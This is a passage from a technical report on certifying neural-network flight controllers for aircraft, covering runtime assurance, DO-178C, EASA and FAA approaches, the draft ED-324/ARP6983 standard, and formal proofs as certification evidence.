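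ASTM's practice still requires the parts that provide the protection to meet the assurance level that the safety assessment calls for, on a scale from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E. If only the monitor and the backup can keep a network's error from causing a crash, they will probably need level A.

### Who checks the checker?

That requirement leads to the main objection to runtime assurance, which is that someone still has to verify the monitor, the backup, the switching rule and the sensors they rely on, and show that the plant model is accurate enough. If a learned inner-loop controller operates near stall, the backup must be able to fly the aircraft there too, and the model must predict whether the backup will succeed. Auto GCAS doesn't cover this case, because its requirements forbid an automatic recovery when the angle of attack is too high or the speed too low.

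An intervention can itself be hazardous. For example, a pull-up that avoids the ground may lead into another aircraft. The developers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

False alarms also reduce protection if they lead pilots to switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably do so. In a 1995 study of what pilots consider needless, pilots dove toward the ground and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery wouldn't bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A neural network has no comfort threshold, but false alarms would still matter in an airliner because passengers have one,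 and an unnecessary 5 g pull-up would injure people.

Defenders of the architecture reply that a monitor and a backup are much easier to verify than the network. Engineers can write down the requirements for both, neither has to perform the mission, and both stay the same when the network changes. Existing methods can verify a preplanned manoeuvre and a simple switching rule. This reply seems right for limits like terrain, altitude and airspace, where a good backup is known, but it is much weaker for the inner loop. If a conventional controller can handle every situation there, the designer may not need the network, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance whenever a simple controller meets the requirements.

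The network's reliability still matters. For airliners, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours. If the backup fails once in 100,000 uses, the combination just meets this target when the backup has to take over once in 10,000 hours, but misses it by a factor of 10,000 when it has to take over every hour. This arithmetic assumes that the two failures are independent. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor could give bad data to the network and the monitor at the same moment, which is one reason Auto GCAS has separate checks on the health of its inputs.

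### Clearance to fly an experiment

Hobbs and colleagues recommend runtime assurance both for testing new controllers safely and as a near-term path to certification. The flights so far support its use in testing much more than its use in certification. On the VISTA, a test pilot was on board and could take over, and did at the end of one test. The altitude floor of 18,700 feet was arbitrary, so crossing it would have spoiled the test without endangering the jet.

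Clearance for such a flight covers a particular aircraft, a trained crew and a list of planned tests. Type certification covers every aircraft built to the approved design, for years of ordinary service in all the conditions its manual permits. Crews in service can't be expected to know the filter's weak points. The FAA research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, assessed runtime assurance among other strategies and still recommended developing new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

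## What aviation authorities require of learned components

Aviation authorities have an established process for approving flight control software, which starts from the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. The severity of that effect determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the software and, for a learned component, whether an authority will consider the application at all.

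### From the worst failure to an assurance level

For large airliners, the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) use nearly the same scale:

| Severity | Typical worst effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B |
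| Major | Significant loss of margin, much higher crew workload | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The figure of one in a billion per flight hour comes from old accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one system-caused accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that limit, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. They also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however rare.

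Authorities don't ask for a software failure rate. A failure rate makes sense for a valve or a circuit board, which can break at any time, but a software error is there from the first flight and causes a failure whenever the triggering situation arises. Testing can't establish such low rates either, because showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340 years on a thousand simulators running day and night. Authorities instead use the assurance level to determine how much evidence the manufacturer has to produce about how it developed and checked the software.

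On a fly-by-wire airliner, computers turn the pilot's inputs into commands for the control surfaces. A sustained wrong elevator command can destroy the aircraft, so the software that computes elevator commands is normally level A. Other functions in the same system can have a lower level if they have less authority over the surfaces, or if the crew has time to notice a fault and disconnect them.

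### What the existing standards demand

Manufacturers usually show compliance by following three industry standards. ARP4761A (2023) describes how to assess safety, ARP4754B (2023) how to develop aircraft and their systems, and DO-178C (2011) how to develop the software.

Engineers begin a safety assessment under ARP4761A by listing each function of the aircraft and asking what happens if it stops, or works wrongly without anyone noticing. They then trace each serious outcome back through the design to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and look for common causes that could produce several of those faults at once. If their faults are independent, three computers that each break down once in 10,000 hours will all break down in the same hour only once in a trillion hours. But if all three run the same neural network, an error in the network makes them give the same wrong command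 at the same moment, so a vote among them won't catch it.

ARP4754B covers the development of the whole system, from requirements to final tests, and the assignment of assurance levels to its parts. If a catastrophe requires errors in two independently developed parts, it lets the manufacturer develop one to level A and the other to as low as level C, or both to level B. The lower level must still match the worst effect that part could have on its own. This rule is important for a network with a verified backup.

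DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software, 69 for level B, 62 for level C and 26 for level D. Its central idea is a chain of requirements. Engineers derive high-level software requirements from the system requirements, then low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then code. They record the links in both directions so they can find requirements that have not been implemented and code that traces to no requirement and may do something nobody asked for.

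The tests come from the requirements. Engineers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. Take a rule that deploys the ground spoilers when the system is armed, the wheels are on the ground and the throttles are at idle:

- Level C requires the tests to run every statement, and one test with all three conditions true could do that.
- Level B also requires every decision to come out both ways, so it needs at least one more test, in which the spoilers stay in.
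- Level A also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes four tests, one with everything true and three with a single condition false.

Code that stays unexercised may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there.

### Why tracing and coverage reveal little about a network

A neural network runs on a short program that multiplies, adds, applies ReLU and repeats. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can reach 100% coverage of its code. Even the level A criterion is easy to meet. If the program implements ReLU as "if the input is negative, output zero", that is one decision with one condition, and the loop passes through it once for every unit. Almost any input to the network switches some units on and others off, so one test covers both outcomes.

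A stricter measure would require the tests to switch every unit both on and off, but this would add little. In the spike network from the discussion of testing, all three units are off at x = 0 and on at x = 2. Tests at these two points therefore achieve full coverage of the units, but both return zero and miss the spike at x = 1.001.

Tracing fails for a different reason. Someone can link all the weights to the requirement "the network shall command the elevator so that the aircraft follows the target angle", but the completed record doesn't show whether the weights do this, or what else they do. The joint industry committee on AI in aviation published these problems in 2021 as a "statement of concerns", which both authorities endorsed, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

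The problem is much smaller when a complete specification exists. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) work with collision-avoidance tables, where every entry is a requirement with a known right answer. They run the network on every entry and store the ones it gets wrong in a small extra table. In flight, the computer checks that table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. Their best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the combined system for horizontal avoidance was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table.

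Any check of a compressed table leaves gaps between the entries, and a flight controller trained in simulation has no table to check against. The closest equivalent is a network that imitates a conventional controller. The conventional controller is then the specification, and the manufacturer has to explain why it doesn't use that controller instead.

### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA moves much of the evidence from the code to the data and the training. It calls this approach learning assurance, which consists of planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers found and corrected the errors in data-driven development. The resulting component must also meet its requirements, handle inputs that weren't in its training data and be robust.

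EASA's detailed guidance on learned components is in its *Concept Paper*, whose Issue 02 appeared in March 2024. The paper is not binding. EASA applies it to individual projects through documents such as certification review items, which record what a particular applicant has to show. According to EASA's 2023 AI roadmap, the agency was already using its first two concept papers this way.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests coming up the right. The paper adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. Roughly, the work goes like this:

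1. Derive the component's requirements from the system's, and define its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is meant to work.
2. Collect and check the data, and keep separate sets for training, validation and final testing.
3. Train the network and verify the trained model.
4. Convert the model into the version that will run on the aircraft, and show that the conversion hasn't degraded it.
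5. Verify that version on its real hardware, first alone and then as part of the system.

Step 4 is easy to overlook, but a proof about the trained network doesn't automatically carry over to the version installed on the aircraft. Developers train networks on powerful computers with high-precision arithmetic, while an aircraft computer may use a different processor and lower precision.

The objectives also require evidence about the whole domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes EASA's suggestion to divide the domain into hypercubes, boxes that each cover a small range of every input variable, and to check that each box contains enough data and that the model is stable there. The number of boxes grows with the number of variables as quickly as it does in reachability analysis, and each box also needs data.

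### Generalisation, stability and robustness

Three of EASA's demands deserve a closer look, because they sound like the guarantees a flight controller needs and aren't quite.

Objective LM-04 calls for applicants to provide quantifiable bounds on generalisation, which is performance on inputs outside the training data. If a network passes a million independent tests without an error, its error rate is below three in a million, with 95% confidence. That is excellent for a system that a pilot consults once per flight, but a controller that issues 50 commands a second makes 180,000 decisions an hour, so the bound allows about one wrong command every two hours.

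This comparison is too harsh, because one wrong command lasts a fiftieth of a second and is usually harmless. But errors tend to occur in succession, because the aircraft stays in nearly the same state from one command to the next. The bound also assumes that the test inputs resemble those the network will receive in service, which for a controller depend on its own earlier commands. A small error can take the aircraft into states that are rare in the test data, where the next error may be larger.

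Stability in EASA's sense means that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, while to a control engineer it means that the closed loop settles. In the earlier unstable example, x′ = x + u, a network that outputs u = −0.5x is stable in EASA's sense, because any change in x changes u by only half as much. But the closed loop is then x′ = 0.5x, so the error still grows without limit.

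Robustness covers adverse conditions, such as noise, unusual combinations of inputs and the edges of the domain. A network can be robust in this sense and still command too weak a correction everywhere.

These demands are therefore useful checks on the component, but the system's requirements have to address closed-loop behavior, at the point where the W-shaped process joins the conventional one. An invariant set or a reachability proof would fit there.

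### The proposed European rules

In November 2025, EASA moved from guidance to a proposed rule, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This first proposal is generic, and a second is to connect it to existing rules in areas such as airworthiness and operations. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave the length of the consultation as three months, but it closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, by 10 September, EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments or the second proposal.

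The proposal covers two of EASA's levels of AI, which describe how much control a person hands over and are separate from the assurance levels. At Level 1, AI assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can decide and act automatically under human oversight. The proposal excludes Level 3, where people supervise from a distance or not at all. A network that moves the elevator acts automatically, so it can't be Level 1. It might count as Level 2 if a pilot can disconnect it, although no pilot can review 50 commands a second.

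EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it doesn't permit continuous or online learning during certified operations. Developers must train offline and introduce new versions through a controlled change process. EASA also said that the framework initially limits how critical an AI system may be.

In June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, whose additions include reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications (EASA, 2026). Most learned inner-loop controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, and this is the first version to cover that method. Comments closed on 12 August. Issue 03 is still a proposed revision of non-binding guidance, and the rule under consultation doesn't include these additions.

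### Whether levels A and B are still excluded

Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA, in Issue 02, as initially accepting only applications whose learned parts contain no level A or B items and are trained by offline supervised learning, where the network learns from examples with known right answers. Newer material may have changed these limits.

EASA's proposed rule almost certainly excludes level A systems. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary of the proposal by the drone publication 120magl, lists systems whose failure could be catastrophic among the exclusions and gives a fully autonomous flight control system as its example.

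It is less certain whether the proposed rule would admit level B functions. The same summary lists the proposal's assurance levels as AL2 to AL6. In standards for air traffic systems, AL1 corresponds roughly to level A, AL2 to level B and AL3 to level C. If EASA uses the same numbering, the proposed rule leaves out only the top level and would admit level B functions. The summary's other example fits this reading, since it assigns AL3 to automated taxiing, a function in the third of five hazard classes. But this is an inference from a secondary source, and the draft may still change.

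Proposed Issue 03 could also shift the boundary slightly. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog post on the proposal's opening chapters, describes a new idea called net safety benefit. According to the post, an EASA panel could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures. A level B function might therefore qualify for level C treatment, while primary flight control would keep its current level.

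Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists several applications for aircraft, including spotting other traffic, visual landing and maintenance inspections, but not primary flight control. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 systems before 2035.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA started with applications instead of general guidance. In its 2024 roadmap, it says existing methods should be used wherever they work, and approvals should start with narrow, less critical functions. The first approvals are to go to "learned" systems rather than "learning" ones, which keep changing in service. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the roadmap treats experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as places to gain experience at lower risk.

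When the rules don't cover part of a design, the FAA and the applicant work out how to handle it in an issue paper for that project. Collins Aerospace took this route with Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot can ignore the suggestion, so the function is only level D.

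Collins described the network and its operational design domain, where the data came from, how it trained the network and how well the network did in tests. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence shows compliance. The approval covers a method of compliance for one function, and it sets a precedent. Although the network was a small part of a larger system, its assurance requirements were not relaxed.

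The precedent covers level D, where DO-178C requires the least. Level D requires tests against the high-level requirements, but not structural coverage or a trace down to the code. Those two requirements begin at level C and make little sense for a network, so Collins and the FAA could agree on level D without having to replace them. Christensen and colleagues cite research that made learned components compatible with conventional processes up to level C in selected cases, such as a classifier for runway signs. They describe standard verification methods as insufficient above that level.

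In meetings with industry, the FAA has also set out six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements. Applied to a network that imitates a conventional pitch controller, they would mean roughly the following:

- **Precision:** how closely the elevator commands match the reference controller's on the modelling data.
- **Behaviour:** what the network commands inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside it.
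- **Expected error:** how large its errors will be, statistically, on new inputs.
- **Level of confidence:** how sure the applicant is of those figures.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the command changes when an input changes a little.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

This list focuses more on the finished network, and less on the process that produced it, than EASA's objectives do. A mathematical proof would suit the list because it also concerns the finished network. But all six items describe the network by itself, so an applicant would still need separate requirements for the closed loop.

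The June 2026 report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* is research, not policy, and doesn't fill that gap. It covers a project that ended in September 2024, and calls for new standards, better ways of handling uncertainty in learned models, and more research on monitoring those models in real time.

### The industry standard that is still a draft

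DO-178C became the common method on both sides of the Atlantic because a joint committee wrote it and both authorities accepted it. The industry is trying to repeat this with a machine learning standard from EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and SAE International. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) reports that authorities are expected to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, so following it would satisfy the coming rules.

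The standard uses the same W-shaped development process as EASA and leaves existing standards in place. Its basic unit is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need, and is assured as a whole. Before implementing the network in ordinary software, the developer must show that the implementation will preserve its performance.

According to slides that the SAE International and EUROCAE committee showed the FAA (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), the first issue of its standard covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, up to level C. If the safety assessment gives a higher level, the manufacturer can't use the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not yet agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B.

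The standard is behind schedule. The first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. On 2 October 2026, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found the standard still listed as a draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026 and lists the working group's next meeting for 7 December, so there seems to be little time left to publish this year.

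The page lists a separate report, due on 30 June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. A second issue of the standard, which has no date, is meant to fill those gaps.

This creates an odd distinction. Suppose one network is trained by reinforcement learning and another is trained to copy the first one's commands. Only the second falls within the first issue's method, because it learned from labelled examples, though the two may behave almost identically. The rule makes sense if the evidence is about the training process, since a reward leaves more room for unintended behaviour than a set of right answers, but less sense if the evidence is about the finished network. The FAA makes a similar objection to the draft, which it thinks concentrates too much on development and too little on what ends up on the aircraft.

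According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency's main worry is whether the standard will be ready in time for EASA's rulemaking. If the European rule comes out first and admits level B, a manufacturer with a level B function could apply but would have no agreed method to follow.

### Military aircraft

Armed forces certify their own aircraft, which is one reason learned controllers have flown on military test jets first. The US handbook MIL-HDBK-516C lists airworthiness criteria for subjects including flight control, software and system safety. Each programme selects and adapts the criteria that apply. European forces use a similar set derived from the handbook.

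US military programmes assess hazards using MIL-STD-882E. It combines severity with probability, as the civil scale does, but measures probability over an aircraft's whole life. Its suggested figure for an "improbable" event is less than one in a million per life. For an aircraft that flies 8,000 hours, that is about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is stricter than the civil target.

A civil airliner that misses the figure doesn't get its certificate, but in a military programme a sufficiently senior official can accept the remaining risk, for example because the aircraft is urgently needed or has nobody on board. The standard also grades software by how much control it has. Software that can cause a catastrophe before anyone can intervene gets the most demanding treatment, including analysis of its requirements, design and code. For a neural network, it is again unclear what there is to analyse.

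Military rules make it easier to fly a learned controller with known gaps in the evidence. Accepting that risk doesn't fill the gaps, and a civil authority has no reason to treat it as proof of safety.

### The record of adaptive flight control

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) traces the first tests of adaptive flight control, in which the controller adjusts itself in flight, to the X-15 rocket plane in the 1960s. It reports that no adaptive flight control system has ever received FAA certification for use in US national airspace.

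The best-known warning about adaptive flight control also comes from the X-15 programme. In November 1967, one of the aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin into a steep dive. The adaptive system then began to oscillate in pitch with its gain, the strength of its corrections, stuck near maximum. The oscillation kept the system from lowering the gain as the air grew denser. The aircraft broke up and Adams was killed. The adaptive system was not the only cause, since the spin came first, but it failed in the kind of emergency that adaptive control is meant to help with.

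Decades later, the NASA–Boeing F-15 flights described earlier had mixed results. More recently, Konatala and colleagues flew a controller that learns in flight on a Cessna Citation II, a small passenger jet that meets the European rules for large aeroplanes. It was the first flight demonstration of online reinforcement learning on an aircraft of that class. The controller uses a simple linear model of the aircraft's response instead of a neural network. It keeps re-estimating this model in flight and uses it to work out how to move the control surfaces to follow the desired pitch and roll rates.

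The team wrote 15 specifications for the controller and checked 11. The checked specifications included following commands, coping with changes of speed and altitude, and giving consistent results under similar conditions. The team lowered the flaps or the landing gear as a substitute for damage, since both change how the aircraft responds. The four unchecked specifications covered turbulence and wind, response quality (such as overshoot), engine failure, and handling qualities. These are among any certification pilot's main concerns, and engine failure is also one of the main reasons for wanting a controller that adapts.

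Konatala and colleagues used tools that generate code meeting aviation software standards, so the obstacle to certifying such a controller is its specification rather than its software. An authority needs to know what the controller will do after damage that nobody has modelled, but the designers chose an adaptive controller because they don't know this themselves.

### What a manufacturer could do today

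As of December 2026, no published civil standard or rule gives a learned primary flight controller a route to type certification on an airliner. A manufacturer may propose special conditions for one, but EASA has said it won't initially accept learned components at level A, the most critical assurance level. The FAA wants to start with the least critical systems, and the draft standard goes no higher than level C.

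The most promising response is probably to make the learned part less critical. In the earlier pitch example, the angle of attack stayed within 2 degrees of its target despite elevator errors of up to 0.5 degrees and the worst assumed gusts. If a conventional controller flies the aircraft and a level A limiter keeps the network's correction within 0.5 degrees, the aircraft in that model stays safe whatever the network outputs. The safety assessment might then rate the network's failure as minor or major instead of catastrophic.

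A correction small enough to be harmless is too small to save a badly damaged aircraft. It might still improve efficiency or ride comfort, and those functions may be worth having at level C or D.

A network with full authority would need runtime assurance, with a verified monitor and backup. Under ARP4754B's rule for independent parts, the monitor and backup could be level A and the network level C, which would be low enough for the draft standard to cover. It is unclear whether authorities would agree. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA allows no reduction in assurance level just because a learned component is part of a larger system. This may or may not rule out a reduction based on independence, and an applicant would have to settle that with EASA at the start of the project.

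Even if EASA agreed, the network and its backup would have to be fully independent, with separate sensors. The first issue of the standard excludes reinforcement learning, so the manufacturer would have to train the network from examples or make a separate case for reinforcement learning.

Engineers can also use reinforcement learning on the ground to discover a good recovery manoeuvre or a better set of controller gains, then write the result down as an ordinary table or formula. The resulting software has readable requirements and traceable code, so DO-178C applies as usual and the authority has no learned component to certify. This works only if the result is simple enough to write down.

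Manufacturers that want to give the network full authority can do so only under experimental permits, in military programmes or on small drones that don't need a type certificate. They can learn from those flights how often the backup has to take over and where the model of the aircraft is wrong. Any later application for a higher level would need this information.

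## Whether a set-based proof can count as certification evidence

A set-based proof covers every starting state and every gust history it assumes, which no test campaign can do. But an authority certifies an aircraft, not a set of equations, and a manufacturer that wants credit for such a proof has to argue from one to the other. The argument has five premises:

1. The model, with its disturbance bounds, contains everything the real aircraft can do.
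2. The network in the proof is the one installed on the aircraft.
3. The starting set covers the operational design domain.
4. The tool that produced the proof is sound.
5. The property it proved implies the safety requirement.

If all five are true, the aircraft meets the requirement, but if any is false, the proof can be correct without applying to the aircraft.

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), defines evidence as a product of the development process that comes with a verifiable statement and helps confirm that the system meets its requirements. A proof easily fits this definition. How much it confirms depends on the five premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

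### What the software standards already allow

In 2011, the US standards body RTCA published DO-333, the formal methods supplement to the civil software certification standard DO-178C. It lets a manufacturer use formal analysis, such as a proof, instead of some reviews and tests. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the manufacturer must state and justify every assumption. Airbus has used proofs in place of some unit tests since the A380.

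Structural coverage means little for code verified by proof, so DO-333 instead requires the proof to cover each requirement completely and the set of requirements to be complete. The code must also have no unintended dependence of outputs on inputs and no parts without a purpose. Some tests on the real hardware are always needed, because a proof about code doesn't show that the processor runs it correctly.

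For a network, the hard part is writing a complete set of requirements. "Turn away from an intruder directly ahead" covers very few of the possible inputs. The requirement in the earlier pitch example was much stronger. It kept the network's elevator command within 0.5 degrees of the original controller's for every state in a box, which rules out any larger hidden spike there. A requirement of this form probably comes closest to what DO-333 demands.

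DO-333 covers only software. ARP4754B addresses whether the aircraft stays within its limits, and it accepts analysis as well as testing. A closed-loop proof could also count as evidence there, but the plant model would then become part of that evidence.

### Does the model contain the real aircraft?

Mathematics can't answer this, so engineers use flight tests. They fly set manoeuvres, such as a quick nose-up command followed by an equal nose-down one, and fit the model's coefficients to the recordings. Then they check the model against other flights that they didn't use for fitting. In the toy pitch model, each recorded moment gives a value for the disturbance:

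w = q′ + 4α + 2q

The disturbance is the difference between the actual motion and the motion predicted with the model. Its assumed limit has to exceed every recorded value, with a margin for values not yet recorded.

No number of flights can prove that w always stays within the limit, though a single exceedance disproves it. Showing with 95% confidence that w exceeds the limit less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 flight hours without an exceedance.

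Suppose they somehow know that gusts exceed the limit once in 10⁵ hours. The proof rules out a loss while gusts stay within the limit, and it establishes nothing about stronger ones. So

rate of loss ≤ 10⁻⁵ per hour × chance that an excessive gust causes a loss

That chance would have to be at most one in 10,000 to meet the usual target of 10⁻⁹, and the proof doesn't show that it is. The proof alone supports a rate of 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times too high.

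The pitch proof allowed 3 degrees per second squared for gusts and 5 for the network's error, but it holds up to a total of 10, so engineers can raise the gust limit to 5. If gusts become ten times rarer with every extra 0.5, they exceed 5 once in 10⁹ hours, and the proof just meets the target. If each tenfold drop takes an extra 1 instead, they exceed 5 once in 10⁷ hours, and the proof misses the target by a factor of 100. Nobody can measure gusts that rare, so engineers have to estimate their rate by extending a curve fitted to milder weather.

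Manufacturers can reasonably reply that aircraft structures have the same problem. Nobody proves that a wing survives every possible gust. The rules for large airliners specify a design gust, 56 feet per second at sea level and normal cruising speeds, and the structure must withstand 1.5 times the resulting load. An authority could specify a design disturbance for controllers in the same way. An invariant set has no such safety factor unless engineers add one. They could do so in the pitch example, where gusts 1.5 times as strong bring the total to 9.5, still under 10.

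That works for gusts, which are the easier part. Ice, damage or a flexible wing can make the equations themselves wrong, and then no modest w covers the difference. Equations are also sometimes changed to suit the verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for verifying the stability of a drone's controller. Its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, so that the tools have to handle only ReLU units. A proof on this benchmark applies to the drone's equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

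### Is the analysed network the one that flies?

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a flight computer rounds. The spike network from the discussion of testing has three units that switch on at 1, 1.001 and 1.002, and its exact output always stays between 0 and 1. If the installed version stores its thresholds in steps of 1/512 to save memory, 1.001 and 1.002 both become about 1.00195, and the output is 1.95 instead of 0 for every input above that. A proof that the output never exceeds 1 is correct for the exact network, but the installed version breaks that bound over half of the input range.

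Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would change this output by only about 0.0002. Errors this small still matter when a property only just holds, and they depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Compilers and graphics processors sometimes reorder sums to save time.

The competition's earlier rules accepted a counterexample that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove the property, another could refute it, and both could be right under the rules. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the conditions exactly, and a fixed version of standard software computes the output. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results are now reproducible but still depend on the software, because the reference calculation also rounds.

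The best remedy is to leave enough margin in the proof to cover rounding error. The pitch proof tolerates a network error of 0.7 degrees and the verifier established a bound of 0.5, which leaves 0.2 degrees for rounding. That should be plenty for a small network in 32-bit arithmetic. Any margin used to cover stronger gusts is no longer available for rounding, though, and with gusts 1.5 times as strong, only 0.05 degrees remain. For coarser arithmetic, engineers need to calculate a bound on the rounding error or use a tool that accounts for it. PyRAT's developers describe their tool, which came third in the 2026 competition, as sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

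Compression is simpler to deal with in principle. A network with fewer weights or lower-precision numbers is a different function, so the proof has to cover the compressed network. The code around the network also matters. Agogino and colleagues count the routines that prepare its inputs and process its outputs as part of the learned component. If one of these routines confuses degrees with radians, the elevator moves by the wrong amount even though the theorem about the network is still true.

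### Does the starting set cover the operational design domain?

An operational design domain often lists a range for each variable, which makes it a box. Suppose the domain in the pitch example allows angle errors of up to 2.5 degrees and pitch rates of up to 5 degrees per second. The largest ellipse that the proof certifies extends exactly to both limits but covers only 79% of the box. The proof does not cover an angle error of 2.4 degrees combined with a pitch rate of 4.8 degrees per second, although both values are within their ranges.

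The domain also includes things that aren't state variables, such as weight, fuel distribution and failed sensors. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a study for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues develop a safety argument for a hypothetical network that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. They expect the foreseeable conditions for most such networks to be unbounded. There may always be a normal input that is unlike anything in the training data and that the network gets wrong.

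That objection is serious for cameras but much weaker for a controller with a dozen sensor readings, each with a known minimum and maximum. A proof can cover every combination of those readings, including the ones missing from the training data, and I expect proofs for controllers like this to be the most useful to an applicant.

The manufacturer can also design the system so that the premise is true. The computer checks that the state is in the certified set (here, 4α² + q² ≤ 25) before the learned controller engages. But refusing to engage can also be a hazard. In the runway example, a filter blocks images that differ too much from the training data. Paul and colleagues classify losing the steering data from all the aircraft's cameras this way as catastrophic.

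### Is the tool sound?

A program can have a bug even when the method it implements is sound. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN and CORA, which produced several of the results in earlier sections, each had only one such case.

These counts include false alarms, which waste time but don't make an unsafe aircraft look safe. They may also miss some false proofs. The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so they catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

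The runner-up, Vibecheck, shows why reputation is a poor guide. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, against 3,164 for the winner, and had no incorrect results. Even with that record, a certification authority would still want a reason to believe Vibecheck's next result.

The standard way to justify relying on a verification tool is to qualify it under DO-330, which has five qualification levels. A tool that generates flight software could insert an error, so for level A software it needs the most demanding level. A verifier can only miss an error, so if it just automates a check, the lowest level is enough, and the manufacturer mainly has to specify what the tool should do and test that it does. If the manufacturer also uses the result to skip other checks, level A and B software requires the next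 level up, with more evidence about how the tool's developers built it. A verifier whose proof replaces robustness tests would probably need this higher level.

A tool doesn't need to be qualified if somebody checks its output instead. Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. For a proof, the tool has to output the proof steps in a form that a much simpler program can check.

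The small network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2, can be proved never to output more than 1. If z is the second unit's output, then y = x − z and z ≥ x − 1, and adding the two gives y ≤ 1. The certificate is the list of constraints and the number by which to multiply each one before adding, here 1 and 1. Finding the multipliers for a large network can take hours, but a short program can check them using only multiplication and addition in exact fractions. Ladner and colleagues name making such proofs compulsory as a long-term goal for the competition.

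### From zonotopes to a theorem prover

Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, apply the same idea to invariant sets. They give two reasons for not relying on reachability tools in safety-critical work. The tools round their numbers, and their code is so heavily optimised for speed that verifying it would be prohibitively expensive. Their method therefore leaves the tool unverified and checks what it produces:

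1. The reachability tool computes a controlled invariant set and the commands allowed in it, both stored as a zonotope.
2. A conversion turns the rounded numbers into exact fractions.
3. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, proves that a Taylor model encloses the motion until the next control update.
4. An ordinary solver looks for numbers showing that the states reached by then lie inside the original set.
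5. KeYmaera X checks those numbers.

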